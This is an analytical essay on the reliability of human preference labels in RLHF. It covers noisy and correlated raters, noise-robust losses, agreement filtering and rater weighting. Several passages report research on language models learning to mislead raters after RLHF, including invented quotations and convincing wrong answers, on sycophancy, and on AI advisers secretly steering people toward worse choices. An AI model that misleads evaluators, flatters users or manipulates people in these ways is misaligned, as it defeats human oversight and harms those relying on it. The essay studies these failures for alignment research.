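A longer version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say cutting long texts is common in popular training software, and that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source. The critics object that the original paper mentioned neither choice and presented the setup as standard practice.

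The critics are right that the QuALITY experiment was not a normal test of RLHF. Its result shows what can happen when neither the model nor the reward has access to the facts, a situation close to a detection rate of zero. The result is relevant to failures that nearly all raters miss, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such an outcome.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so the 28% of answers that were still wrong in their rerun might have been more convincing than before. But even if raters' approval of wrong answers had again risen from 46.7% to 70.2%, the share of all answers that were wrong but approved would have fallen from about 24% to 20%. The critics also tested only the Chatbot Arena version, although they expect the other to have the same problem.

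The programming result looks more reliable. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The bigger limitation is that the reward came from two easy tests, not human labels, so the experiment shows what happens when training optimises a check that resembles what raters do.

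### Small models and hurried raters

The models in Wen and colleagues' experiment were small even in 2024 and are far weaker than current ones, which could bias the result in either direction. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes and, given enough information, can earn a high reward by being right. It can also write a more convincing defence of a wrong answer. The rerun with Llama 3.1 supports the first effect but can't rule out the second.

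Time pressure is a serious objection to the QuALITY result. Raters had three minutes for a passage of 5,000 tokens, which takes about 15 minutes to read at a typical speed. With more time, more of them would surely have caught the invented quotations. Raters on APPS had more suitable conditions and used most of their ten minutes, but they still missed more errors after training. Wen and colleagues note that people who vote on public comparison sites may spend only a minute or so, which is less than the QuALITY raters had.

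Better pay may not solve the problem. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked labels suggested by an AI system. When they had to correct every label they marked as wrong, they made fewer corrections and left more errors in place. Paying the top performers a bonus made no meaningful difference. People with more positive attitudes towards AI also tended to correct less.

### Later evidence on training

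*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a pattern similar to Wen and colleagues' results. After RLHF, the evaluator gave a perfect rating to more than 80% of a model's answers, a 48% increase. In a marketplace test, the model also used more of all four kinds of misleading language that the researchers measured, which were empty rhetoric, vague "weasel words", unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to create a false impression). The increases were smaller on political questions, from about 4% for paltering to 10% for weasel words. The ratings measured satisfaction, so they don't show whether the evaluator missed the misleading language or noticed it and didn't mind.

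Evidence from late 2026 suggests that most sycophancy arises before preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models with three to eight billion parameters after each stage of training. Most of the sycophancy was already there once the models had learned to predict text and imitate example answers. Preference training increased it in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

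One test measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer to a maths or medical question when the user pushed back. Preference training reduced this rate from 53.4% to 48.0% in SmolLM3 and from 50.9% to 45.1% in Tülu 3, but raised it from 60.5% to 63.8% in OLMo 3.

These results fit better with the idea that preference training leaves existing sycophancy in place than with the idea that it usually creates sycophancy or makes it much worse. After preference training, the models still scored between 45% and 92% on the three tests. Sharma and colleagues had similarly found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began. They reasoned that a reward model that strongly penalised sycophancy would have trained it out. In Yang and colleagues' nine comparisons, the largest reduction from preference training was 5.8 points.

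## What a reward model learns from noisy labels

A reward model can be more accurate than the labels that train it. It fits its scores to thousands of comparisons, so independent mistakes about similar answers tend to cancel out, and the model can recover a pattern that no single label shows reliably. "Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements", the paper on DeepMind's dialogue agent Sparrow, remarks that even low agreement can give a useful signal.

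Reward models can also respond to small details. Stiennon and colleagues had raters make minimal edits that improved a summary, then checked whether their reward models preferred the edited version. The larger model did so 82.8% of the time, almost as often as a separate group of people (84.1%). When another test reversed the roles of the people in a summary, the model preferred the original 97.2% of the time. But when an improving edit made the summary shorter, the model preferred it only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. Raters had to spot these improvements to write them, so the editing test doesn't cover defects that raters miss.

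### Flipping labels at random

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, tested how much random error a reward model can tolerate. They took four public datasets, swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random share of pairs, and trained four reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They conclude that performance holds up until 30% to 40% of pairs are swapped.

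Their detailed results are less favourable. At a flip rate of 30%, the models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their best accuracy, and 13 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset kept more than 90%. These percentages look better than they are because random guessing is right half the time. If a model's best accuracy were 70%, guessing would achieve about 71% of it. Keeping 79% would mean an accuracy of about 55%, and keeping 95% would mean 66.5%.

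The flips also made the models less confident. If 90% of raters prefer an answer and 30% of labels flip, the share of labels favouring that answer falls to 66%. Most labels still favour the better answer, so accuracy barely changes, but the score gap that fits the labels falls from 2.2 to 0.66. Shen and colleagues found that predicted probabilities drifted towards 50% in this way on every dataset.

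The label flips improved the models' calibration, which is how well predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. On UltraFeedback, a dataset with AI-written labels, the calibration error fell from 0.183 to 0.086. The models trained on the original labels were overconfident, and the flips made their predictions less confident.

The next stage of training uses the reward model's scores, so it matters that label noise shrinks the gaps between them. At a flip rate of 30%, no answer can win more than 70% of the recorded votes, so an answer that 99% of raters reject gets a penalty of 0.83, not much more than the 0.66 for one that 90% reject. The reward model's accuracy may therefore understate the damage. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Gao, Alon and Metzler that a 10% increase in the flip rate can reduce the trained language model's win rate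 by 30%.

The case for optimism depends on label flips being unrelated to content. Shen and colleagues guaranteed this by flipping every label with the same probability. As long as that probability is below 50%, the labels still favor the better answer on average. But real errors can be concentrated in particular pairs. In the example of the two renewal programs, 60% of raters chose the one that fails on 29 February, a flip rate of 60%. If such pairs make up 2% of a dataset and the flip rate elsewhere is 16%, the average is only 16.9%, but the model learns to prefer the worse answer on that 2%.

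### Correcting the loss

Several training methods try to compensate for flipped labels. The standard loss for a comparison is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the recorded choice. Conservative DPO, a variant of direct preference optimization, replaces it with

loss = −(1 − ε) log p − ε log(1 − p)

where ε is the developer's estimate of the flip rate. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, use the same formula for reward models, under the name label smoothing. The standard loss keeps falling as p approaches 1, so a single wrong label can widen the score gap without limit. The new loss is lowest when p is 1 − ε. With ε at 16%, the gap stops growing at about 1.66.

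This makes the model more cautious, but doesn't undo the flips. Chowdhury and colleagues' robust DPO does, using

loss = [−(1 − ε) log p + ε log(1 − p)] / (1 − 2ε)

Averaged over random label flips, the robust DPO loss equals the standard loss on the original labels. If 73% of recorded votes favour an answer and 16% of labels have flipped, robust DPO trains the model towards an 84% probability that the answer is preferred, while conservative DPO trains it towards 66%.

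Both methods assume that every pair has the same flip rate, and neither changes which answer is ahead. If 16% of the votes on the two renewal programs flip, robust DPO restores the broken program's original share of 60%, as intended, and the model still learns that the broken program is better.

### Flip rates that vary by item

Xu and colleagues let the flip rate differ from pair to pair. Their method, flipping-aware DPO, uses the loss

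loss = −log[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)]

where each pair has its own ε. A second, much simpler model estimates ε from the answers' length, how predictable their text is, and how far apart their current scores are. When ε is 50%, the pair has no effect on training. Above 50%, training pushes towards the answer that the rater rejected, so in principle the method could correct a mistake that most raters make.

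It is hard to know when to do that. Suppose 68% of raters choose answer B. That could mean that 68% prefer it and no labels flipped, that 80% prefer it and a fifth of labels flipped, or that only 20% prefer it and four fifths flipped. These explanations predict the same votes, so the method has to rely on its features to choose between them. Length might indicate that raters were tired, but none of the three features would reveal a leap-year bug.

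Xu and colleagues prove that training with their loss produces the same model as training on clean data if the flip rates are correct. They also prove that training converges quickly on the flip rates if the model already predicts the true preferences. In practice, the method has to learn the flip rates and the preferences together. They also attribute flips to outside factors, such as distraction or tampering, rather than to errors in people's decisions. Under this definition, a rater's careful choice of the broken program is not an error to correct.

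### What noise estimates measure

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the noise in five datasets with Cleanlab, a program that flags labels when a model's predictions contradict them strongly enough.

| Dataset | Who labelled it | Samples | Flagged | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 118,251 | 1,702 | 1.44% |
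| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 1,013 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 97,816 | 5,957 | 6.09% |
| HH | People | 321,600 | 125,334 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 169,809 | 47.77% |

A flagged label is hard to predict, but not necessarily a mistake. Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) contains pairs of responses from Reddit. If 47.77% of its labels really were random flips, learning from it would take about 500 times as many labels as learning from clean data. More likely, the model has no access to much of what decides a preference on Reddit.

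The form of the labels probably matters too. For HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, Pan and colleagues divided scores for single answers into high and low, but HH contains only choices between two answers. Its 321,600 samples are exactly twice the 160,800 pairs in its training set, which suggests that the researchers labeled each answer separately as chosen or rejected. A good answer can lose to a better one, so a model that sees only the losing answer and judges it good would contradict a correct label.

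Other methods give different estimates for HH. Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained ten reward models on it, and the models' average score favoured the answer the human had rejected on about 25% of pairs. In Yeh and colleagues' study, all eight reward models contradicted the label on 7% of pairs, and at least five did on 26%. The estimated noise rate therefore depends heavily on how much contradiction counts as an error.

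A low estimate doesn't establish that labels are correct either, because a model that has learned the raters' shared errors will predict the same wrong labels. Pan and colleagues nevertheless treat the three datasets with low estimates as reliable ground truth in their experiments.

They used these datasets to test SelectiveRM, which looks for labels that conflict with the model's scores for similar texts and leaves them out of training. When they flipped 20% of the labels, SelectiveRM's average squared error on HelpSteer was 0.063, compared with 0.083 for ordinary training. On PKU-SafeRLHF, it was 0.057, compared with 0.089. But the flip rates depended only on whether a label was positive or negative, so the test did not reproduce errors that depend on what an answer says.

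According to the SelectiveRM paper, the method may struggle in adversarial settings where noise resembles a genuine pattern. Ordinary raters can create the same problem. If most of them overlook leap-year bugs, their labels on similar programs will be consistent, and the label from a rater who caught the bug will look like the error.

### Filtering out disagreement

Some developers routinely remove unreliable labels before training, which seems like an obvious improvement. The public release of HelpSteer2, for example, excludes samples on which raters strongly disagreed.

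Stiennon and colleagues found that filtering the labels generally made their reward models less accurate. Their raters recorded how confident they were in each choice. Low-confidence labels were less useful than the others, but including them still helped. Dropping the raters who agreed least with the researchers didn't improve accuracy either. Doubling the amount of data increased accuracy by about 1.1 points, so a filter that discards half the labels has to add at least that much accuracy through better labels to be worthwhile.

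In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) used the same summaries to test which level of agreement is best for training. Among the pairs with many votes, one split 11 to 11 and another 22 to 0. They trained a reward model on each of four sets of 2,000 pairs: those with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a spread of agreement levels, and a random sample. When tested on 1,267 other pairs, the model trained on the spread was the most accurate, and the one trained on the lowest-agreement pairs was by far the least accurate.

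The ranking changed when the models' scores were compared with experts' ratings of news summaries. The table gives Kendall correlations, where 1 means the model and the experts put the summaries in the same order and 0 means their orders are unrelated.

| Training set | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
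| Spread of levels | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The most accurate model overall was much worse at recognising factual errors than the one trained on high-agreement pairs. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would have missed this. But Gooding and Mansoor say that the random sample had nearly the same mix of agreement as the spread, and those two sets still differ by 0.34 on factual consistency, so some of the variation in the table may be chance.

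They think high agreement has this drawback because people agree most when one answer is obviously better, so a model trained only on such pairs may learn superficial cues. *Secrets of RLHF* reports a similar result. It sorted HH by how strongly its ten reward models supported the human label, then trained new models on each tenth of the data. The tenth with the strongest support didn't produce the best model, and the two with the weakest support produced models that did worse than guessing.

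Reversing the labels in those last two groups improved accuracy, so many of them were probably mistakes. GPT-4 agreed with only 16.4% of the 500 least supported labels in the validation set, compared with 95.6% of the 500 best supported. But reversing labels is riskier than deleting them. If a label has little support because one rater noticed something that the models and GPT-4 missed, reversing it makes a correct label wrong.

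Filtering out disagreement can do similar damage. Suppose three people rate each pair like the two renewal programs, 60% of raters choose the broken program, and the developer keeps only unanimous results. All three raters choose the broken program 21.6% of the time and the sound one 6.4% of the time. The filter discards the other 72% of pairs, including every pair where one rater spotted the bug and the other two preferred the tidier layout. Among the remaining pairs, the broken program wins 77% of the time instead of 60%, and its score advantage triples from 0.41 to 1.22.

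The same filter helps when most raters notice the defect. If 80% of them choose the sound program, it wins 98.5% of the unanimous pairs. Filtering by agreement increases the majority answer's share of the labels, so it reduces random error but makes shared error worse.

### Contested pairs

If a developer keeps the contested pairs, an ordinary reward model still tends to pick a clear winner. Zhang and colleagues trained one to predict HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores, using ratings combined across raters. The average difference between the two answers' predicted scores was 1.57 points when raters agreed on a winner, 1.22 when their preferences diverged, and 1.34 when each answer had at least one rater who considered it significantly better. AI judges behaved similarly. On MultiPref, a language model named a winner in 73.8% of diverging pairs and 73.1% of pairs with high agreement.

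Combining the ratings removes the minority's votes, but training on every individual rating didn't solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a small gap between two answers' scores could identify the pairs that raters disagreed on. The AUROC was between 0.40 and 0.49 for all the standard models, slightly worse than chance (0.5). A model that gives each answer a single score can't distinguish two equally good answers from two that divide people.

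Distributional reward models predict how raters' scores for an answer would vary, not just a single score. In one version, the model predicts the average and variance of each answer's scores, which gives a probability distribution for the difference between two answers. A difference of less than half a point counts as a tie, half a point to 1.5 points as a slight preference, and anything more as a significant one. Training adjusts the averages and variances until the predicted probabilities of these outcomes match the raters' choices. Another version predicts how likely raters are to give an answer each score from 1 to 5.

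The first version identified contested pairs with an AUROC of 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, and predicted preferences as accurately as standard models. The second reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2 but was slightly less accurate at predicting preferences. These are modest improvements over chance, which is 0.5.

Zhang and colleagues suggest removing contested pairs or handling them separately during training. Reviewing these pairs more closely could uncover defects that some raters noticed, but most of the disagreements might be about other things. The researchers used a distributional model to pick the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a test for AI assistants. Of these, 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing, and eight were underspecified. A defect that nearly everyone misses would produce little disagreement, so the model would be unlikely to flag it.

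### The ceiling on measured accuracy

Developers usually judge a reward model by how often it agrees with human raters on pairs it hasn't seen. If 84% of the raters' labels are right, a model that always picks the better answer will score 84%. On pairs like the two renewal programs, where only 40% of the labels are right, that model will score 40%, and a model that prefers tidy code will score 60%. Choosing the reward model with the highest score can therefore mean choosing the one that best reproduces the raters' mistakes.

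When there is no right answer to compare with, researchers estimate the ceiling on a model's accuracy from how often people agree. *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) did this for AI-generated graphic designs. Two groups of five professional designers compared images on criteria such as typography and colour. On average, a designer matched the majority of their group 74.1% of the time, which the researchers treat as the ceiling for a model that imitates the group. Their best model reached 61.1%, so they conclude that it could still improve by about 13 points.

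That ceiling is too high because each designer's own vote helps determine the majority. Five people flipping coins would match their own majority 68.75% of the time. (The paper gives 62.5%, apparently because it leaves out unanimous votes.)

A fairer test compares each designer with the other four, counting a tie as half a match. The groups were unanimous on 17.3% of pairs, split 4–1 on 36.1% and split 3–2 on 46.6%. Everyone matches the rest in a unanimous group, and four of the five do in a 4–1 split. In a 3–2 split, the three in the majority each face a 2–2 tie and the other two are each outvoted 3–1, so the average match rate is 30%. Overall, a designer matches the other four about 60% of the time.

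The model's task was to match the majority of all five designers, which is slightly more predictable. If designers are interchangeable, a new designer would match that majority about 62% of the time, so the model's 61.1% is close to human level. The model still has room to improve on cases where the five were unanimous. It was right on 65.3% of these, while a new designer would be right on about 73%.

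### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Random label flips are a poor model of the errors made by a supervisor who doesn't fully understand the task. Burns and colleagues studied this kind of supervision in 2023 by having small language models label training data for larger ones. On classification tasks, the larger model could become more reliable than the labels it learned from, an effect they called weak-to-strong generalisation.

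Systematic mistakes limit this benefit, because the larger model can learn to repeat them, as the network did in Reidsma and Carletta's simulation.

In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) extended this research to written answers. They used small models to supervise larger ones on maths problems, database queries and safe responses to instructions. The small models first wrote example answers for the larger ones to imitate and then chose between pairs of the larger models' answers. The researchers argue that errors from such supervisors, or from people short of time, tend to be systematic because they come from faulty reasoning or social biases.

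The larger models outperformed the supervisors they imitated, although they also copied some of their errors. Preference training with DPO then added little or nothing, and sometimes made performance worse. DPO improved the results when the researchers replaced the small model's choices on maths problems with correct ones.

Ye and colleagues trace the failure to the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point. When the comparisons were unreliable, a weak penalty let the model exploit the supervisor's errors, while a strong one prevented the large changes the model needed to undo the mistakes it had copied.

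Their alternative, iterative label refinement, uses comparisons to improve the example answers instead. The supervisor compares each original example with a new answer from the larger model, and the preferred one goes into the training set. The researchers then train a fresh model on the updated examples and repeat. The method worked better than DPO in all four combinations of task and models they tested, and again when people working under time limits provided both the examples and the comparisons.

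The comparisons therefore contained useful information that DPO failed to use. But Ye and colleagues did not test random flips at the same error rate, so it is unclear how much of DPO's failure came from the pattern of the errors and how much from their number. Refinement also depends on the supervisor's choices. If the supervisor consistently prefers programs with the leap-year bug, each round will replace more correct examples with buggy ones.

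## What combining several raters can and cannot recover

A developer can ask several people to label the same pair and combine their choices, most simply by majority vote. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet worked out when majority voting helps, a result now called the jury theorem.

The theorem assumes that one of two options is right, that every voter picks it with the same probability p, and that voters make their mistakes independently. If p is above 50%, larger groups do better, and their accuracy approaches 100% as they grow. If p is below 50%, larger groups do worse, and a single voter beats any majority. With three voters, the majority is right with probability

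p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

| Accuracy of one rater | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 98% |
| 55% | 57% | 59% | 69% |
| 45% | 43% | 41% | 31% |

The same raters can be right more than half the time on most pairs and less than half the time on a few. Suppose they are right 84% of the time on ordinary pairs, but only 40% of the time on the 2% of pairs that resemble the two renewal programs. Taking the majority of five raises overall accuracy from 83% to 96%, but lowers accuracy on the affected pairs from 40% to 32%. A developer who tracked only overall accuracy would see a large improvement. Sharma and colleagues raise the same limit when they doubt that non-experts can be used to correct convincing falsehoods.

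### Three votes instead of one

Stiennon and colleagues tested voting on part of their summary data. A single rater agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the most common choice among three raters agreed with them 77% of the time.

Suppose the researchers were as fallible as the raters and everyone's mistakes were independent. Agreement of 72% then means that each person is right about 83% of the time. A majority of three would be right 92% of the time and would match a researcher on about 78% of pairs:

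0.92 × 0.83 + 0.08 × 0.17 ≈ 0.78

Other assumptions fit the observed 77% agreement less well. Voting should have raised agreement from 72% to 81% if the researchers were always right, and left it unchanged if all the disagreement came from pairs on which everyone was guessing. The actual increase suggests that much of the ordinary error in this dataset was random and that voting removed some of it.

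The test can't detect mistakes that the researchers shared with the raters. Suppose everyone, including the researchers, picks the wrong response on one pair in five. Agreement is 100% on those pairs, so it must be 65% on the rest to average 72%. Voting would then raise overall agreement to 76%, which is as close to the observed 77% as the 78% expected if mistakes were independent. But the majority would be right on only 70% of pairs instead of 92%. Shared mistakes are plausible here because the researchers had trained the raters on their own choices and kept those who agreed with them.

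Despite the improvement, Stiennon and colleagues usually collected just one label per pair so that they could cover more pairs. That makes sense if the errors are random, since a reward model averages over similar pairs anyway.

### Acting on a single objection

A majority vote counts a rater who missed a defect as much as one who found it. A developer can instead ask raters to flag defects, and can send an answer for further review once it has enough flags.

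Suppose each of five raters independently notices a failure 30% of the time and wrongly flags a sound answer 5% of the time. The last column of the table assumes 2% of answers have the failure.

| Flags needed, out of five raters | Failures caught | Sound answers flagged | Share of flagged answers with the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 83% | 23% | 7% |
| Two | 47% | 2.3% | 30% |
| Three (a majority) | 16% | 0.1% | 74% |

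The chance that all five raters miss the flaw is 0.7⁵, or 17%, so a rule that acts on any flag catches 83% of flaws. A rule that needs a majority catches only 16%, which is worse than the 30% a single rater catches. With 25 raters, it would catch less than 2%, because under the jury theorem, adding raters makes a majority less likely to be right when each rater's detection rate is below 50%.

To act on every flag, reviewers would have to examine about 238 of 1,000 answers to find 17 of the 20 failures. Whether that much work is practical depends on how hard the flags are to check. A reviewer can confirm "this crashes on 29 February" in a minute by running the program, but "this advice seems too harsh" may take a long discussion and still not be settled. The reviewer also has to be able to recognise the failure once someone has pointed it out.

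A preference vote can favor the sound answer even when too few raters notice the flaw for a majority to flag it, because raters who notice nothing still choose an answer. If 30% of raters notice the flaw and the rest split evenly, the sound answer gets 65% of the votes and wins a vote among five people 76% of the time. It loses that advantage if the failing answer looks better to enough of the raters who miss the flaw.

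### When the average hides what nobody notices

The 83% figure holds only if every failure has the same 30% detection rate. The average would also be 30% if raters noticed a third of the failures 90% of the time and never noticed the others.

With five raters, a single-flag rule and a majority rule would then each catch 33% of failures, and no panel, however large, could catch more than a third. For any given average detection rate, a single-flag rule catches a smaller share of failures when some are harder to detect than others, so 83% is the best case.

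| Detection rates, averaging 30% | One rater | Majority of five | Any flag from five | Any flag from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% for every failure | 30% | 16% | 83% | Nearly 100% |
| 90% for a third, 0% for the rest | 30% | 33% | 33% | 33% |

A developer with a set of known failures could tell these cases apart by showing each failure to two raters. Both would notice it 9% of the time in the first case and 27% of the time in the second. With ordinary preference data, the developer can't run this check because they don't know which answers contain failures that neither rater noticed.

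### How many raters a panel is worth

Raters who tend to notice or miss the same things add less information than independent ones. If any two raters' votes have a correlation of ρ, a panel of k raters is worth only as much as

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent raters. This is the formula that Lee used for sample sizes, solved for the other variable. It comes from the variance of an average. If one vote has variance v, the average of k independent votes has variance v/k. Correlation multiplies that by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, and the formula gives the number of independent votes with the same variance.

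As k grows, the result approaches 1/ρ. A panel with a correlation of 0.1 can never be worth more than ten independent raters.

| Correlation between raters | 5 raters | 25 raters | 100 raters | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 25 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 7.4 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

In the example where raters notice a third of the failures 90% of the time and never notice the rest, the correlation in what they notice is 0.86, so five raters are equivalent to 1.1 independent ones.

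The formula measures how precisely a panel estimates what raters think on average. It doesn't measure whether that average is right.

Raters who never meet can still make correlated errors. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, point out that jurors all see the same evidence, and that the facts of the case influence their votes only through it. The standard jury theorem assumes that votes are independent given the truth, but misleading evidence will mislead many jurors at once. Raters likewise all see the same two answers. If a program's defect isn't apparent from reading the code and trying a few ordinary dates, adding raters who do only that won't reveal it.

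Dietrich and Spiekermann argue in *Jury Theorems* (2016) that the theorem's two requirements, independence and competence, are in fundamental tension. In preference data, for example, raters may be right well over half the time across a whole dataset, but their mistakes cluster on the same hard pairs and so aren't independent. Their votes on any one pair may be independent, but most raters are wrong on some pairs, so the competence requirement fails there.

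### When raters consult the same AI

Raters who have never met can share a source of error if they use AI tools. OpenAI's contractors are not allowed to use AI for their work, but Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, found that several had been fired for doing so. One contractor said they saw people using AI "all the time". Reviewers had internal instructions to look for an overall pattern, and contractors described warning signs such as repetitive wording, unusual punctuation and very fast work.

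The report relies on anonymous contractors and gives no measured rate. The work also included writing critiques, where copied text leaves traces. A rater who only copied an AI's choice between two answers would be much harder to catch.

Copying matters most when the AI is wrong. Suppose some raters copy the same AI and the others judge independently with accuracy p. When the AI is wrong, the majority of a very large panel will still be right as long as the share of raters who copy is below 1 − 1/(2p). That limit is about 40% if the independent raters are right 84% of the time, and about 17% if they are right 60% of the time.

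An AI can make each rater better but the panel worse. Suppose five raters each independently notice a failure 30% of the time, so at least one notices it 83% of the time. They start relying on an AI that notices 60% of such failures. Each rater is now twice as likely to catch a failure, but all five catch the same ones, so the panel's detection rate falls to 60%. The loss would be greater if the AI came from the same family as the model being judged and tended to overlook the kinds of mistakes that family makes.

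A 2026 Anthropic experiment shows how strongly an AI can lead experts to the same judgments. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 specialists in causal inference an AI coding agent and data about an advisory programme for farms. The specialists had to make four decisions about the analysis and then recommend whether to expand or end the programme. One decision was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or relative to operating costs (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*).

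Both options were defensible each time. A coin flip, which the participants didn't know about, determined which one the agent would favour. The agent made an honest case for its side. According to *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (Cornelißen, 2026), the agent had instructions to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way.

On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's side 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. They were 53 percentage points more likely to abandon a position they had taken if the agent opposed it than if the agent supported it. Afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments when justifying their choices, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Asking raters whether an AI influenced them would therefore miss much of its influence.

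If many analysts used one model with the same lean, any two of them would make the same choice about 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²). If the analysts would otherwise split evenly, that corresponds to a correlation of 0.52, so however many there were, they would be worth no more than two independent analysts. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the experiment, includes the researchers' warning that widespread use of one model could create a false consensus.

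The effect on the final recommendation is less certain. The coin flip for that decision moved recommendations by 17 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started, as Cornelißen notes. Because both options were defensible, the experiment measured a shared tendency to choose one option rather than shared error. The agent may have prevented mistakes. According to 凤凰网, 6% of the analyses done with it had serious flaws, compared with 55% of those done without it, although the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the group without AI.

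Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes another experiment, by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, in which 233 people rated financial or emotional choices before and after talking to an AI adviser. Each choice had one best option and three designed to be worse. Advisers secretly instructed to promote a worse option raised the odds that people would prefer it five- to eightfold, and most people still called these advisers helpful. Because the advisers were deliberately misleading, the study doesn't show how often ordinary AI tools give bad advice.

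People also differ in how much they rely on AI. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) describes 20 professionals who did the same data science task with the same agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the task but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task down and checked the agent's work.

Asking raters to record a choice before they consult an AI, and again afterward, would preserve their independent judgment. The developer could then use both labels, since the later one may be more accurate and the earlier one is less likely to repeat the AI's mistakes.

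### Giving reliable raters more weight

Majority voting treats all raters equally, which wastes information if some are much better than others. If a rater's accuracy is a, and mistakes are independent, the best weight for that person's vote is

log(a / (1 − a))

A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. In a panel with one 90% rater and four 60% raters, an unweighted majority vote is right 79% of the time. With these weights, the best rater outvotes the other four combined, so the panel is right 90% of the time.

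Cox also spoke to a contractor for several AI companies who sometimes chose at random and sometimes deliberately picked the worst answer. A rater who always chose at random would have a weight of zero, while one who reliably picked the worst answer would have a negative weight, so the developer could learn from their votes by reversing them. The contractor's votes are harder to use because any one of them could be a guess or sabotage.

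Developers don't know in advance how accurate their raters are. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed estimating this from the votes. Their method starts with a rough guess at the right answer for each item, such as the majority choice. It scores raters by how often they match those guesses, then recalculates the probable right answers, giving more weight to raters who scored well. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing. This procedure is an example of expectation-maximisation (EM).

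This works well when better raters are more likely to agree with the consensus, but it fails when a rater disagrees because the consensus is wrong.

Suppose 80% of pairs are ordinary, and five raters are each right on 90% of them. In each of the other 20%, one answer has a hidden defect that makes it look better. One rater tests programs carefully and is right on 90% of these pairs too. The other four are right on 10% of them.

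| | Careful rater | Each of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary pairs | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy on pairs with a hidden defect | 90% | 10% |
| True overall accuracy | 90% | 74% |
| Accuracy estimated from the votes | 74% | 90% |
| Weight | 1.05 | 2.20 |

The method swaps the two accuracies, estimating the careful rater's as the lower one. The other four raters agree on the wrong answer to most of the defective pairs, so the method treats that answer as correct and counts the careful rater's correct answers as mistakes. More data doesn't help, because these votes look exactly like those from four raters who are 90% accurate and one who is 74% accurate. The method therefore gives the careful rater less than half the weight of any other rater.

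A few pairs with known right answers could correct this, but only if they contained the kind of defect that the other raters miss. All five raters would look equally good on ordinary pairs.

### Two methods for language models

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies Dawid and Skene's approach to preference data, in a method called Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO). The method allows three labels: A is better, B is better, or a tie. For each rater, it estimates a table of how often they give each label, depending on which label is true. The table can capture habits such as calling too many ties. A rater's reliability is their average accuracy across the three true labels.

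RGPO then picks the most probable label for each pair, drops the probable ties, and gives pairs more weight in training if reliable raters agree on them. It measures agreement with

s = 1 − H

where H is the entropy of the weighted vote, which is 1 for an even split and 0 for a unanimous one. The pair's weight in training is

½(tanh(s/λ) + 1)

where λ controls how sharply the weight rises with agreement. With five equally reliable raters and λ at 0.5, a 3–2 vote has a weight of 0.53, a 4–1 vote has 0.75 and a unanimous vote has 0.98. Contested pairs always keep at least half of the full weight, so this is gentler than filtering them out.

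The fewer raters who notice a hidden failure, the more strongly the weights favour the flawed response. If one of five raters notices that a program fails on 29 February and the other four prefer it for its layout, the pair trains the model towards the broken program with a weight of 0.75. That weight rises to 0.98 if no rater notices.

Huang and colleagues report better results than standard methods on alignment benchmarks. They also argue that their reliability scores don't unfairly penalise people who judged many ambiguous pairs. But the tables have no term for a pair's difficulty, so a rater who gets the hardest pairs will still tend to look less accurate.

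Many datasets have only one label per pair, which leaves no other votes for comparison. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, use the language model's own predictions instead. Their method calculates the probability that a recorded label is correct as

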